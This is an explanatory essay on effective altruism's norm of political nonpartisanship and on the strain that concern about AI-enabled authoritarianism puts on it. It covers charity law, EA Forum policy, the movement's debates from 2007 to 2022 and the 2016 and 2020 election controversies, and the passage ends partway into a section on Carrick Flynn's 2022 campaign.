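# Effective altruism's political neutrality and the fight against AI-enabled authoritarianism

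## What political neutrality means in effective altruism, and what strains it

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find how their time and money can do the most good. The oldest of its main organizations is GiveWell, a charity evaluator in San Francisco that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. In 2009, Bernadette Young and the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. 80,000 Hours (2011) advises people on careers, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, or CEA (2012), supports the community. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Karnofsky set it up with Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and by June 2025 it had directed more than $4 billion to causes including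 global health, farm animal welfare and the risks of advanced AI.

These organisations have mostly kept out of contests between parties and candidates. That habit has been under strain since about 2025, because some EA researchers and funders now count the use of advanced AI to seize or entrench power among the leading risks. It is hard to work on that risk for long without judging particular governments and leaders.

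### Four things that go by the name of neutrality

People in and around EA use "neutrality" to mean at least four different attitudes, and some of the disagreement over politics comes from switching between these meanings.

One sense of neutrality is impartial concern. *What is effective altruism?*, an introduction to the movement, describes impartial altruism as giving everyone's interests equal weight, no matter where or when they live. The movement's *Frequently asked questions and common objections* uses the word "neutral" in this sense when discussing how to compare benefits to different people and to animals of different species. Impartial concern is about how to weigh beneficiaries' interests, and it doesn't determine whether to favor a political party. Someone who weighs all lives equally might conclude that one party's foreign aid budget would save far more lives than the other's,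 and campaign for that party.

Political neutrality can also mean staying out of politics altogether, but EA bodies do not do this. *What is effective altruism?* lists helping to create the Apollo Programme for Biodefense among the movement's achievements. The programme is a proposal for billions of dollars of public spending to prevent the next pandemic, which is a political demand regardless of which party adopts it.

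Neutrality can also mean favouring no party, which is the sense of "nonpartisan" used here. A nonpartisan body may still hold strong views on policy. The Center for Reducing Suffering's essay *The Case for Being Nonpartisan* uses the word to mean declining to join a political tribe, not being "unprincipled, centrist, or reluctant to take strong stances".

Finally, bipartisanship means working openly with people in both main US parties, or funding them. It differs from nonpartisanship, though the two can look alike. A bipartisan group needs allies in both parties, whereas a nonpartisan one could refuse to meet any politician. A donor who gives to the campaigns of one Democrat and one Republican has still backed two candidates, and both donations would be illegal for an American charity.

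### What the law forbids, and what EA added to it

Effective altruism's neutrality norm is to favour no party. It takes four forms: charity law, organisations' policies, the rules of the movement's online forum, and personal custom. Charity law is the most binding, but it covers less than many people suppose.

GiveWell and most other American charities are 501(c)(3) organisations, named after the section of the tax code that exempts them. The IRS, the federal tax agency, states in *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* that they are "absolutely prohibited" from taking part in a campaign for or against any candidate for elective office. A charity that breaks the rule can lose its exemption and owe excise taxes. Charities may still take positions on public issues, including those that divide the candidates in an election.

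The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2007–41* (2007) illustrates where a charity's permitted advocacy becomes forbidden campaigning, using 21 hypothetical cases, nine of which it finds to be violations. In one permitted case, a university buys newspaper advertisements shortly before a primary in which a sitting senator is running. The advertisement names the senator, says the senator has opposed similar measures in the past, and asks readers to call and demand a vote for a pending education bill. This is lawful because the Senate is about to vote on the bill, the advertisement does not mention the election, and education has not been an issue between the senator and any opponent. In a forbidden case, an education charity runs radio spots shortly before a governor's re-election contest. The spots give statistics on poor school funding and end by asking listeners to tell the governor what they think. They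 break the rule even though they do not mention the governor's position, because no vote is pending, the spots are not part of an ongoing series, and the governor's opponent has made school funding a campaign theme. In another case, a charity's director breaks the rule without naming anyone, by calling for mass transit a month before an election in which it is a decisive issue and urging the audience to use their power at the polls.

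The rule leaves more room for work on authoritarianism than the phrase "absolutely prohibited" suggests. The regulations define a candidate as someone who seeks elective office or whom others propose for it. A charity may therefore criticise what a government does with AI and name the official responsible. The risk of breaking the rule grows as that official's next election approaches, especially if an opponent has taken up the same criticism.

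The ban is being challenged in court. According to The Christian Century's *DOJ asks appeals court to allow churches to endorse political candidates*, it was still in place in late September 2026, when Justice Department lawyers asked an appeals court to overturn a decision that had preserved it. *DOJ Asks Fifth Circuit to Revive NRB's Johnson Amendment Case* (da Silva, 2026) gives the view of the lead plaintiff, a Christian broadcasters' association. By that account, the question on appeal is whether a judge was right to dismiss the case in March 2026, and the agreement that the plaintiffs want the court to approve covers only certain church communications. A win would not directly benefit secular charities.

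Donors who want to back candidates can give to other kinds of organizations, such as a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" nonprofit whose donors get no tax deduction. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 81-95* (1981) concludes that one such group can give candidates money and services and keep its tax exemption, because its primary activity is still promoting social welfare. The group may owe tax because of its campaign spending. A group whose primary activity is rating candidates does not qualify for the exemption. The ruling sets no percentage at which political activity becomes primary.

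A super PAC is even freer, because it may take unlimited contributions from individuals, companies and unions to pay for independent political spending, according to the Federal Election Commission's (FEC's) *Political Action Committees (PACs)*. It could, for example, buy an advertisement that urges voters to defeat a named senator, but not at the request of the senator's challenger. The rule in the FEC's archived *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers* excludes spending in concert with a candidate, a campaign or a party. A super PAC also may not give money to candidates directly and must report its donors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*.

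CEA and Giving What We Can are also charities in England and Wales, where the Charity Commission regulates them. The Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities* includes a case in which a party invites a charity to comment on its draft manifesto. The charity may accept if it comments only on the parts that affect its beneficiaries and makes the same offer to the other main parties. A chief executive may not, in that capacity, sign a newspaper letter supporting a candidate. The reasoning is that a charity that endorses a party for its climate policy also endorses its views on tax and defence.

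English charity law also restricts political activity outside elections. An organisation that exists only to stop a new runway cannot register as a charity because its purpose is political, and presumably neither could one that exists only to stop a government's AI policy. But the Charity Commission does not count calling on a government to obey existing law or respect fundamental rights as political activity, which helps charities that want to defend courts or elections. The same principles apply to work overseas, so an Oxford charity cannot endorse a candidate in either Britain or America.

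EA organisations have policies that go beyond the law. In *Advice for EA org staff and EA group organisers* (2024), staff of Effective Ventures, the charities that then housed CEA, told local organisers not to hold political meetings in EA offices or advertise an event about a candidate as an EA event. They also advised groups that invite a politician to speak about policy or careers to invite speakers from several parties. US law does not require this, since a charity may host a single officeholder who appears in that capacity and does not discuss the election. The staff wrote that the upside of political work "could be extremely high", but they worried that causes would become identified with one party and that the next government might then undo what the last one had agreed to.

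The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, also keeps posts for or against particular candidates off its front page by default.

The law hardly restricts individuals. In the IRS cases, a hospital's chief executive may appear by name and job title in a candidate's advertisement, provided the endorsement is personal and the hospital pays for nothing. A university president may not make the same endorsement in a column in the alumni newsletter, even if the president pays for the space. *Advice for EA org staff and EA group organisers* sets a stricter standard, under which a disclaimer may not be enough if the speaker reaches the audience through an EA job. Within those limits, whether a well-known EA researcher endorses anyone is a matter of custom, which no regulator enforces and which can change as quickly as people's opinions do.

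### The argument that puts the norm under strain

AI-enabled authoritarianism is the use of AI by a leader, a government or a small group to gain or keep power free of democratic checks. Rulers have always needed soldiers to follow orders and clerks to process arrests, and if enough of them refuse, the plan fails. AI systems that could do this work and obeyed whoever controlled them would remove that check. This could happen suddenly in an AI-enabled coup, the subject of a 2025 report by the research group Forethought. It could also happen through democratic backsliding, in which people in office gradually weaken elections, courts and the press, and AI makes it cheaper to watch opponents or replace reluctant officials. The outcome was already familiar in EA. *What is effective altruism?* warns in a single sentence that badly handled AI could bring "an extreme concentration of power in the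 hands of a tiny elite", then moves straight on to a worse case in which humans lose control of the AI systems themselves.

The difficulty for a nonpartisan movement fits in three steps:

1. Some of the people who might use AI to escape democratic checks may hold office now.
2. Reducing the risk may then mean opposing them.
3. Opposing people in office looks partisan, even when the standard would condemn any party's leaders for the same acts.

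If all of this is right, an organisation may be unable to address the whole risk without losing its reputation for neutrality.

Supporters of neutrality mostly dispute step 2. They would reduce the danger with safeguards that bind whoever is in power, such as outside audits of whose instructions an AI system follows, or legal limits on who may command military AI. Such rules need votes from more than one party. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that a cause caught up in a culture war invites backlash and has fewer people willing to help it.

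Advocates of open opposition can accept this argument and still think some risks are serious enough to justify looking partisan. They also doubt that safeguards are a workable alternative, because people in government must pass and obey them, and the leader most likely to abuse AI is the least likely to do either.

Conservative critics reject step 1 as it applies to the Trump administration, which they regard as an elected government using its lawful powers. They also reject the premise, implicit in step 3, that the standard is general. The Center for Reducing Suffering noted that David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, reposted an article that portrayed EA as a left-wing movement. On that view, EA's opposition is partisan.

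Critics on the left object instead that step 1 looks for the danger in the wrong place. Companies and very rich people own the AI systems, and EA is close to both. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that many adherents have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These critics say a movement in that position was never neutral about power.

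"Opposing" in step 2 can mean two things, which the law treats differently. Any charity may oppose what officials do, such as issuing a surveillance order or dismissing an inspector, if it is careful about timing around elections. Charities may not oppose officials' re-election, so that work has to go through a 501(c)(4), a super PAC or private citizens. If criticizing particular acts is enough, the conflict is with EA's own policies and customs, which the movement could change at any time. But if the officials must be voted out, the law prevents charities from helping, even if EA changes its customs.

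### Who is making the judgement

Step 3 would be less of a problem if EA were politically mixed, but its members lean heavily left in the EA Survey, a voluntary questionnaire that Rethink Priorities runs every year or two. In the *EA Survey 2022*, 76.6% of the 3,567 respondents leaned left and 2.9% leaned right. In 2024, with 2,078 respondents, the figures were 70% and 4.5%, with another 11.9% in the centre and 7.3% libertarian. The number of left-leaning respondents for each right-leaning one therefore fell from about 26 to about 16. The movement may have drifted towards the centre, or the change may only reflect who answered, since the sample shrank by two fifths. Nobody knows the movement's true make-up, so nobody can check how well the sample matches it, but no plausible correction would bring left and right near balance.

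Support for particular politicians may be even more lopsided. The Forum post *When does it make sense to support/oppose political candidates on EA grounds?*, from the time of the 2020 US election, cites a poll in an EA politics group on Facebook that found one Trump supporter among 82 voters. The post acknowledges that the poll was not scientific.

The label "left" needs qualifying. *The Effective Altruist Approach to Politics (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)*, by a writer sympathetic to the movement, jokes that its politics look "absurdly progressive", then argues that its members are liberals in the philosophical sense, who support markets and private property as well as civil liberties. That separates them from much of the left, but the distinction is unlikely to impress a Republican official, who will see the 70% figure. Forlini cites the same figure in calling EA a "textbook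 political target" for Trump.

The official has some reason to be suspicious, because an outsider can see a verdict and who reached it, but not their motives. Suppose a group that leans left by 16 to 1 finds that a right-wing government threatens democracy. The group might have applied a fair standard, or its members might already have disliked the government. Either would make the verdict likely, so the verdict gives an outsider little evidence of which is true. The same group's verdict against a left-wing government would be more convincing, because it would go against the members' sympathies. The imbalance also makes it harder for the group to notice its own bias. Right-leaning members would be the most likely to notice a standard that slightly favours the left, and EA has few of them.

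## How the norm formed, 2007 to 2019

Effective altruism's habit of avoiding party politics grew out of several separate arguments, some of them older than the movement's name, rather than a founding rule. The arguments differ in strength and in which political activities they count against.

### Reasons for staying out

The most quoted argument is that politics impairs reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI researcher whose blog essays gave rise to the rationalist community, which overlaps with EA. In *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007), he wrote that people in a political dispute treat arguments as soldiers. They back every argument for their side and attack every argument against it, because conceding a point feels like treachery. Scientists who weigh evidence fairly at work can lose that ability once a question becomes partisan. As an example of needless politics, Yudkowsky cites a stock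 puzzle in AI research that asks whether Nixon is a pacifist, given that all Quakers are pacifists, no Republicans are, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. Using Nixon adds nothing to the logic and may make Republican students feel unwelcome. Yudkowsky advised writers who need a political example to use Louis XVI.

"Politics is the Mind-Killer" supports less than its title suggests. Yudkowsky wrote that he was not telling people to be apolitical and that politics is an important domain for individuals to reason about. His evidence is a story about evolution that he treats as obvious and does not test. A group that stops discussing parties also keeps its allegiances, and in one as politically lopsided as EA, silence can leave a shared assumption unchallenged. The argument is a good reason to keep campaign posts off a forum's front page, but it does not settle whether a donor who has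 thought the matter through in private should back a candidate.

Robin Hanson, an economist who shared a blog with Yudkowsky at the time, was more concerned with where effort is effective. In *Policy Tug-O-War* (2007), Hanson pictured every possible policy as a point in a space with thousands or millions of dimensions. Parties fight over very few of these dimensions. The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal found that a single one accounts for 85% of the variation in votes in Congress. Hanson compared these fights to a tug-of-war and advised pulling the rope sideways, by working on dimensions the parties aren't fighting over. One more person arguing about the overall tax rate has little effect, and little reason to be confident about which direction is better. Someone who asks whether this year's tax should depend on last year's income, while keeping the overall rate and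 the share the rich pay fixed, meets few opponents and may be among the first to study the question.

Proposals to spend more on preventing pandemics fit this description well. But Hanson cautioned that the reformer needs a secure position and a suitable audience, and will find it harder to win support, because listeners try to work out which side a proposal helps and distrust anyone whose side they can't identify. A proposal also stops being a sideways pull once a party takes it up. Some questions, such as whether an official must obey a court, have only two sides and so leave no room for a sideways pull.

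A related argument starts from neglectedness, the EA term for how little money and effort a problem already gets, because elections get a great deal of both. 80,000 Hours' *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?* estimated that in 2020 the two presidential campaigns and their allies were likely to have about $30 for each voter in the states that might decide the result. Voters there hear from campaigns so often that another message does little. The blogger Scott Alexander, a sympathiser with no formal tie to EA, made a similar comparison for politics in general. In *Beware Systemic Change* (2015), he estimated that one Washington think tank, the Brookings Institution, spent about $100 million a year, well above what the whole world spent on deworming.

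Crowding varies a lot, though. Joe Biden's campaign had only about $3 per voter in the 2020 primaries, when far more voters were open to switching. The argument also assumes that each extra dollar does less than the one before, which may be wrong for large political efforts. The Forum post *Summary of my academic paper “Effective Altruism and Systemic Change”* argues that returns can rise once enough resources go in.

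Recruitment was another reason for neutrality, since a young movement needs allies everywhere. Alexander noted that only 7% of Americans fully supported open borders, and complained that fellow enthusiasts were sharing images that mocked everyone else as bigots. Somebody who wants to fight malaria but disagrees about immigration would see those images and leave. The more issues the movement has a known view on, the more likely any given person is to reject one of those views. Alexander also cited an EA summit where several people threatened to quit the movement because the organisers added meat to a menu they had advertised as vegetarian.

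These are anecdotes, and experiments on how much trust an organisation loses by taking sides came later. The reasoning is sound but incomplete. It applies to any divisive commitment, and EA made others, such as taking up AI risk even though several people had argued that talking about it put recruits off. Deciding whether to take a political stand requires weighing lost recruits against an estimate of the good the stand might do.

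### What one vote is worth

Some EA writers had tried to do that from early on. Carl Shulman's essay *Politics as Charity* was circulating by 2010. 80,000 Hours later published a much fuller calculation, which its researcher Wiblin introduced to the Forum in *How much does a vote matter?* (2020).

The calculation begins with the chance that one vote decides the result. In a committee with four other members, each equally likely to vote either way, the others split two against two in 6 of 16 cases. A coin toss would break half of those ties the right way, so the fifth vote changes the outcome about 19% of the time. With 16 other voters the figure is about 10%, and it keeps falling roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of voters. Real voters do not choose at random, so the statistician Andrew Gelman of Columbia University built a model from polls and past results. It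 gives a chance of around 1 in 10 million in a state that could tip a reasonably close presidential election, and effectively zero in California. *Casting the Decisive Vote* (Ord 2023) gives a rougher rule: unless the result is a foregone conclusion, the chance cannot be much lower than one divided by the number of voters.

The other half of the calculation is what the winner controls. The US federal government was due to spend about $17.5 trillion over four years, so for a voter in a tipping-point state:

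1/10,000,000 × $17.5 trillion = $1.75 million

That is the average amount of spending a vote influences, but the good it does depends on how differently the candidates would use the money. 80,000 Hours supposes that one party would spend 0.5% of national income on foreign aid and the other 0.3%. The difference is about $178 billion over a term, so a vote shifts $17,800 in expectation. For a voter who is only 75% sure which candidate is better, that figure halves to $8,900, because the 25% chance of backing the wrong one offsets part of the gain (0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5).

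The same figure can be used to value a campaign donation. Researchers running experiments with door-knocking and phone banks had estimated the cost of one extra vote at $30 to $100, but a 2020 paper on television advertising in presidential races suggested $100 to $1,000, which 80,000 Hours by then thought more typical. At that price, each dollar given to a campaign would move about $9 to $89 of foreign aid, which looks like very good value.

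The example generously assumes that the parties differ by roughly the entire foreign aid programme, which is about 1% of the federal budget, or $175 billion over four years, by a figure that 80,000 Hours quotes. If they differ by a tenth of that, a donated dollar moves between 89 cents and $8.90, and the donor might do better with a malaria charity. UnHerd objected more generally that existing commitments take up most of the budget and that presidents have surprisingly little power. 80,000 Hours answers that because budgets are hard to change, any change also lasts longer.

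A harder objection is that an election is close only when about half the voters disagree with you, so it is unclear why you should trust your own choice. 80,000 Hours replies that most voters know little about politics (in 2014 only 38% of Americans knew which party controlled the House of Representatives) and that many are not trying to pick the best result for the whole world. This reply is fair for the average voter but weaker for well-informed voters who disagree with you.

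The formula's result also has no upper limit. 80,000 Hours calculates that if one candidate brings a 1 in 500 risk of nuclear war and the other 1 in 1,000, that difference alone makes a vote worth $25,000. Anyone who thinks a candidate might end free elections can enter an even larger number, and partisans find such numbers easy to believe. So the calculation refutes the claim that elections are always too crowded to be worth the effort, but its result depends on the kind of judgement that Yudkowsky distrusted.

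### The dispute over systemic change

Critics on the left thought the whole discussion was too narrow. They cared less about which party won than about the institutions that neither party tries to change. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan made this criticism in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), a review of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*. She called EA a "conservative movement" because it accepts the world as it is and looks for the best thing one person can do within it. In her view, MacAskill did not address the deep sources of misery, such as trade rules, debt and the exploitation of labour, or the forces that sustain them.

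Srinivasan's example was MacAskill's advice to an Oxford student who was considering a career in Parliament. MacAskill put the odds of success for ambitious students on her course at 1 in 30, estimated the resources an MP controls, and valued the attempt at £8 million. Srinivasan doubted that anyone with less conventional ambitions would pass such a test, since nobody can estimate the probability of a revolution or the monetary value of an unrecognisable society. She conceded that nothing in EA's principles rules out radical change, and that a person could even earn money to pay for it, as Friedrich Engels worked at a Manchester mill to support Karl Marx. But she argued that the calculations add less to common sense as problems become more political.

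Alexander's *Beware Systemic Change* quotes the review but uses Engels to make the opposite point. Alexander distinguishes problems where everyone wants the same outcome and only resources are lacking, such as healing the sick, from conflicts where people want opposite things, such as the minimum wage. Most of the essay is a dialogue about the conflicts. Bob, the sceptic, imagines effective altruists raising $10 million for each party, which would leave the race unchanged and use up $20 million that could have treated the sick. Alice replies that nearly all the money would go to one side. Bob asks how they know it is the right side. He argues that everyone else in politics has also studied the question, that research does not reliably help people beat the stock market, and that educated people in the 1920s admired the Soviet Union. Engels picked the most influential thinker of the age, funded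 him well and, in Bob's view, helped to bring about mass murder. Bob concludes, "I am a coward and will stick to buying bed nets".

Alice has the stronger argument in the first exchange, as the surveys of EA's politics confirm. The comparison with the stock market is also weak, because voters are not paid for correcting bad policies the way investors are paid for correcting mispriced shares. The history is more troubling, but a few famous errors by clever people do not show how often clever people err, and funding a revolution is very different from funding a candidate whose term ends in four years. Alexander later added a note that he was no longer sure he agreed with this part of the essay. He stood by the part on recruitment, which he saw as a drawback that other considerations might outweigh.

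EA's leaders instead said they were entirely in favour of systemic change where it did the most good. Their examples included members who campaigned on immigration and factory farming, and the Open Philanthropy Project, which GiveWell had set up in large part to study advocacy in the United States. The argument has continued, and Freiman (2025) contends in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?* that the prevailing versions of the critique are mistaken. The leaders' reply refutes the charge that EA rejects politics on principle. It is a weaker answer to Srinivasan's complaint about power, because the examples are mostly reforms that an existing government could be persuaded to adopt. The reply also let EA organisations take up policy work without saying anything about political parties.

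### Whether private giving can be politically innocent

In *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem* (2020), the political theorist Theodore Lechterman argued that charitable giving has political effects whatever the donor intends, and that a donor who turns to politics instead may repeat the same mistakes.

Lechterman first argues that bed nets and deworming pills leave in place the failed public health systems that let malaria and parasites spread. Free services from abroad may make those systems worse by relieving governments of pressure to provide care, drawing skilled staff away from public agencies, and giving citizens less reason to hold the state to account. He thinks effective altruists overlook this because they favour randomised trials. Researchers cannot randomly assign health systems to countries as they can nets to villages, so donors who insist on the best evidence end up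 funding small interventions. Yet China's agricultural reforms are commonly credited with lifting 800 million people out of poverty. By EA's own expected-value reasoning, a modest chance of helping to bring about change on that scale could be worth more than near-certain success with nets.

Aid can also limit people's freedom. On one philosophical account, people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. The standard example is a slave with a kind owner. A donor who decides which villages get medicine, and who may leave when next year's charity rankings change, has this kind of power. Lechterman adds that rich outsiders treat residents as inferiors when they impose their priorities because they can pay for them. He cites a survey of 60,000 people in 50 countries in which the very poor tended to name powerlessness and humiliation, rather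 than physical discomfort, as their main complaints.

The claim that aid displaces government services is the weakest part of this argument. It draws on general theories of development, and GiveWell acknowledges in the reports Lechterman cites that it has little information about what governments would have paid for otherwise. Asking a parent whose child has malaria to wait for a better health ministry is also asking a lot, and Lechterman accepts that emergencies can justify direct aid. These doubts don't affect the point about power, which holds even if the nets work perfectly.

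Most of these critics recommended political advocacy, but Lechterman thinks EA would probably do it badly. The philosopher Peter Singer had praised an Oxfam campaign that persuaded Ghana's government to spend oil money on small farmers, and put its one-year return at 580%. Lechterman objects that this figure leaves out the decades Oxfam spent building its reputation and local partnerships, and that the next budget could undo the gain. He cites the political scientist Steven Teles's comparison of liberal and conservative funders in America from the 1970s to the 2000s. The liberals chased measurable results, while the conservatives built up organisations and accepted losses along the way. Teles thinks the conservatives' patience helps explain their later hold on the public agenda.

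Successful advocacy would create a different problem, because rich advocates can drown out everyone else. The Gates, Broad and Walton foundations spent nearly two decades promoting business-style school reforms, which wealthy Americans favoured much more than ordinary Americans did. Lechterman compares this to shouting down an opponent at a town meeting, since neither a loud voice nor a large fortune makes an opinion more credible.

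He offers some remedies but admits that none is fully satisfying. Donors could run aid programmes as trials that the local public may adopt or reject, or help poor people organise and speak for themselves. They could also limit their advocacy to countering the undue influence of others, such as tobacco companies that market cigarettes in poor countries.

Lechterman's argument is uncomfortable for a movement that avoids parties, because a strictly nonpartisan charity can still decide, without a vote, what health care strangers receive. But the argument doesn't help partisans either, since a large campaign donation is a very clear case of wealth buying political voice. The remedy that comes closest to permitting such a donation is countering someone else's undue influence, and most big donors probably believe they are already doing that.

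### The 2016 donations and the 2017 principles

In September 2016 the movement's largest funders, Moskovitz and Tuna, set the custom aside and pledged $20 million to help Hillary Clinton and other Democrats defeat Donald Trump and other Republicans. According to PBS, Moskovitz had made only one federal campaign contribution before that summer, $5,200 in 2013. The Center for Public Integrity reported that he and Tuna each gave $416,100 in August to a joint fund for Clinton's campaign and its allies. In October Moskovitz announced another $15 million, which brought the two pledges to $35 million. Heavy (2016) reported that $8 million of the new pledge was for political action committees and $7 million for nonpartisan voter registration, and Salon (2016) reported that it would support work aimed at millennial and independent voters.

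The couple explained themselves in a post titled "Compelled to Act". According to Gizmodo, they described their usual aim as working out how to do "the most good" with what they had. They wrote that they had always voted for Democratic nominees but considered themselves independent thinkers who respected candidates on both sides. In a passage that the International Business Times quoted, they also expressed reservations about anyone using large sums to influence elections, a worry that Lechterman would later publish.

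Giving to Clinton's side was a poor bet by the crowding argument. Fortune (2016) reported that her campaign and its supporting groups had already raised more than $435 million, against $160 million for Trump, so the first pledge added less than 5% to the richer side's total. Clinton lost, but the result doesn't show whether the bet was a good one. The couple said they gave because of how much they thought the two candidates differed, and that part of the vote calculation has no upper limit. They gave as private citizens, which charity law allows, but their fortune also paid for Open Philanthropy, so a Republican official might not have cared much about the distinction.

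Five months after the second pledge, CEA published its guiding principles, the nearest thing the movement had to a constitution. In *Introducing CEA's Guiding Principles*, MacAskill (2017) explained that he had first wanted all of EA to agree on principles, with a panel to make recommendations about violations. Others feared that this would give one body too much influence and start quarrels, so CEA wrote down its own understanding of EA and invited others to endorse it. Nine organisations did, including 80,000 Hours and Animal Charity Evaluators, as did several individuals, among them Karnofsky, Ord and Singer.

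The principles are commitment to others, a scientific mindset, openness, integrity and a collaborative spirit. The text does not mention parties, elections or governments. Some of it is a reason to keep out of party politics, since signatories resolve to treat people of different worldviews with respect and recognise that their actions reflect on EA's reputation. Other parts are a reason not to rule party politics out, since the community commits itself to no cause in advance, is open to "any reasonable methods", and will change course if the evidence shows a better way to help. When a commenter asked why the principles left out unity, the reply was that CEA did not want to sound as if people must agree with the majority on specific topics or leave.

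The neutrality norm therefore rested on law and custom. Members could read the 2017 text as permission to campaign if they had good evidence that a candidate endangered millions of people, or as a reason not to if they feared for the movement's reputation.

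## Elections test the norm, 2020 to 2024

The 2017 principles left open whether members could campaign for candidates in the movement's own spaces. EA Forum staff settled the question for their website with a short policy, introduced during the 2020 US presidential race and still in force in 2025.

### What the Forum keeps off its front page

The policy bans nothing and only affects how easily people come across a post. "Frontpage" posts appear on the homepage. "Personal Blog" posts do not, unless a reader has changed the default settings, though anyone can find them in the full list of posts, on the writer's profile and on topic pages. The EA Forum puts three kinds of political post in the Personal Blog:

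- posts for or against a particular candidate or group of candidates, such as "Why effective altruists should vote for candidate Y"
- posts that ask neutrally what readers think of a candidate, because the answers will mostly be advocacy
- posts on policies with only a tenuous link to the main EA causes, such as what a politician's position on gun rights means for EA voters

Two kinds of political post can go on the front page: general systems for evaluating any candidate, and discussions of policy that bear directly on core EA causes, such as a campaign to increase Canadian development aid.

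The staff reasoned that partisan argument tends to polarise public forums, takes up a lot of a community's attention and can become emotionally charged. Their worry is close to Yudkowsky's, and they acted on it with a rule about page layout. They cited their experience but gave no example from the EA Forum itself.

One reader asked about vote-trading, in which people in different places agree to vote for each other's preferred candidates, usually to one side's benefit. The reply was that a post about it seemed fine, since it is hard to discuss political reform without thinking about who gains. Only a post that praised a reform because it would elect one party and throw out the other should stay off the front page. Because this test depends on the writer's argument rather than on who would benefit, a careful partisan could pass it by writing only about the mechanism.

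Another reader complained that the EA Forum has no official list of main EA causes and does not define "tenuous". Some people, for example, think animal exploitation is inseparable from capitalism and would consider economic policy central to animal welfare. The vagueness matters most for a new cause. A post about whether officials obey court orders has a tenuous link to EA if EA's causes are malaria, farm animals and AI systems that escape human control, but a direct link if they also include power concentration.

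The staff also reserve the right to make exceptions. For example, if a "Destroy Human Civilization" party's candidate were leading the polls in a nuclear-armed nation, they think that would merit a front-page post about how to stop the candidate.

The joke uses an easy case because the party's name makes the candidate's intentions clear. In a real election people would disagree about a candidate's intentions, and a moderator who applied the exception would have to take a side. The policy sets no threshold for how bad or how likely the harm must be, and it leaves the decision to whoever runs the site. In August 2025 that meant five moderators, with six advisers, according to the EA Forum's *Guide to norms on the Forum*. Users could appeal, but the team was still developing a process for outside review of every appeal. The guide's summary of the politics rules omits the exception.

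The Forum also belongs to a charity, which may not oppose candidates. If staff kept other campaign posts off the homepage but promoted one about how to stop a particular politician, the charity could appear to be campaigning. Staff therefore have strong reasons not to use the exception unless the case is nearly as clear as the one in the joke.

### The 2020 post against Trump

In October 2020, Forum member Ian David Moss posted about efforts to support Democrats in that year's US elections. The Forum's policy would have allowed the post in the Personal Blog, but readers voted it down almost to zero within 12 hours, and Moss withdrew it. He replaced it with two posts, one recommending ways to help in the election and the other, *When does it make sense to support/oppose political candidates on EA grounds?*, making the case for getting involved at all.

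Moss argued that Trump was exceptionally bad for causes EA already cared about. His administration had sought large cuts to the Centers for Disease Control, disbanded a pandemic preparedness body in 2018 and ended an early warning programme for new diseases in 2019. It had stopped funding the World Health Organization, which had relied on the United States for 15% of its budget, including money for malaria. It had also left the Paris climate agreement and politicised the civil service. Moss ended the list with two sentences on the threat to democracy, saying that Trump had refused to commit to a peaceful transfer of power and had called for imprisoning political opponents. Moss mentioned AI only as an issue that Trump might one day make partisan.

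Moss granted that politics is usually too crowded to be worth the money, but argued that very high stakes can outweigh this. He answered the worry that partisanship would reduce EA's influence by saying that the civil rights, anti-apartheid and gun rights movements had been both political and effective, and that the American Civil Liberties Union had grown a great deal since it came out against Trump in 2016. He did not expect EA to split, because so few members supported Trump.

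The comparison with mass movements is weak because, as one commenter explained, EA had only a few thousand people, many of whom wanted technical jobs in government where they could make changes without a public fight. The commenter compared having them campaign to arming people who normally use scalpels for a machine-gun battle. If the public came to see concern for future generations as one party's issue, a biosecurity bill that might have passed quietly could become a partisan fight, and the harm would reach beyond the people who had campaigned. The commenter thought the damage would be smaller if people acted as individuals, the movement's best-known figures stayed out, and support went to both parties.

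Others doubted that the members' agreement about Trump was good evidence. They argued that members' opinions were not independent, because EA's members were young, young people tended to oppose Trump, and most had picked up their politics from their feeds. One commenter admitted to being afraid to say anything publicly that might sound like support for Trump, and noted that nobody had defended the Republicans in any of these threads. Moss responded by listing some things he liked about Trump, including the president's reluctance to enter foreign wars. The commenter replied, fairly, that someone who had just written a post against Trump could praise him without risk.

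Commenters on the thread also challenged Moss's claim that 17 of the 18 states with the most COVID-19 cases per head had voted for Trump in 2016. One pointed out that about 8 of the 12 states with the most deaths per head had not voted for him, including the top four. Another added that the early outbreaks had hit international cities when testing was scarce, so many of their cases had gone uncounted. Moss's misleading figure made a contested question look settled, the kind of mistake the Forum's policy is supposed to discourage. But commenters noticed it and discussed it calmly, which counts in favour of allowing such posts.

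Moss mainly proposed a panel, endorsed by EA's leaders, that would review candidates and ballot measures around the world and decide case by case when the movement should act. The community might then vote on its decisions. Aaron Gertler, a moderator who said he was writing as an individual, replied that EA had no such official body for any other cause. He said anyone could start one and try to earn people's trust, and that he would trust it more if its most common advice was to support neither candidate. Another commenter suggested that opposition from somewhere between 10% and 30% of engaged members should be enough to block a campaign.

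Gertler counted the responses and found that almost everyone wanted EA to stay out of partisan politics, and that none argued for supporting Trump. Gertler thought Trump much more dangerous than a generic leader. He had told readers that the companion post would not go on the front page, though he expressed support for its cause. The members largely agreed about the candidate and still did not want the movement to campaign, so a survey of their political views is little help in predicting whether they would accept open opposition.

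### Carrick Flynn's campaign

In 2022 Forum users were much keener on Carrick Flynn, a Democrat and fellow effective altruist who had researched pandemic preparedness at Oxford. Flynn ran in the primary for a new congressional seat in Oregon, and individual effective altruists gave his campaign roughly $900,000, by one estimate on the Forum. Moss was struck by the contrast with the usual resistance to campaigning. He thought a candidate's ties to EA should matter less than what the candidate would do in office.

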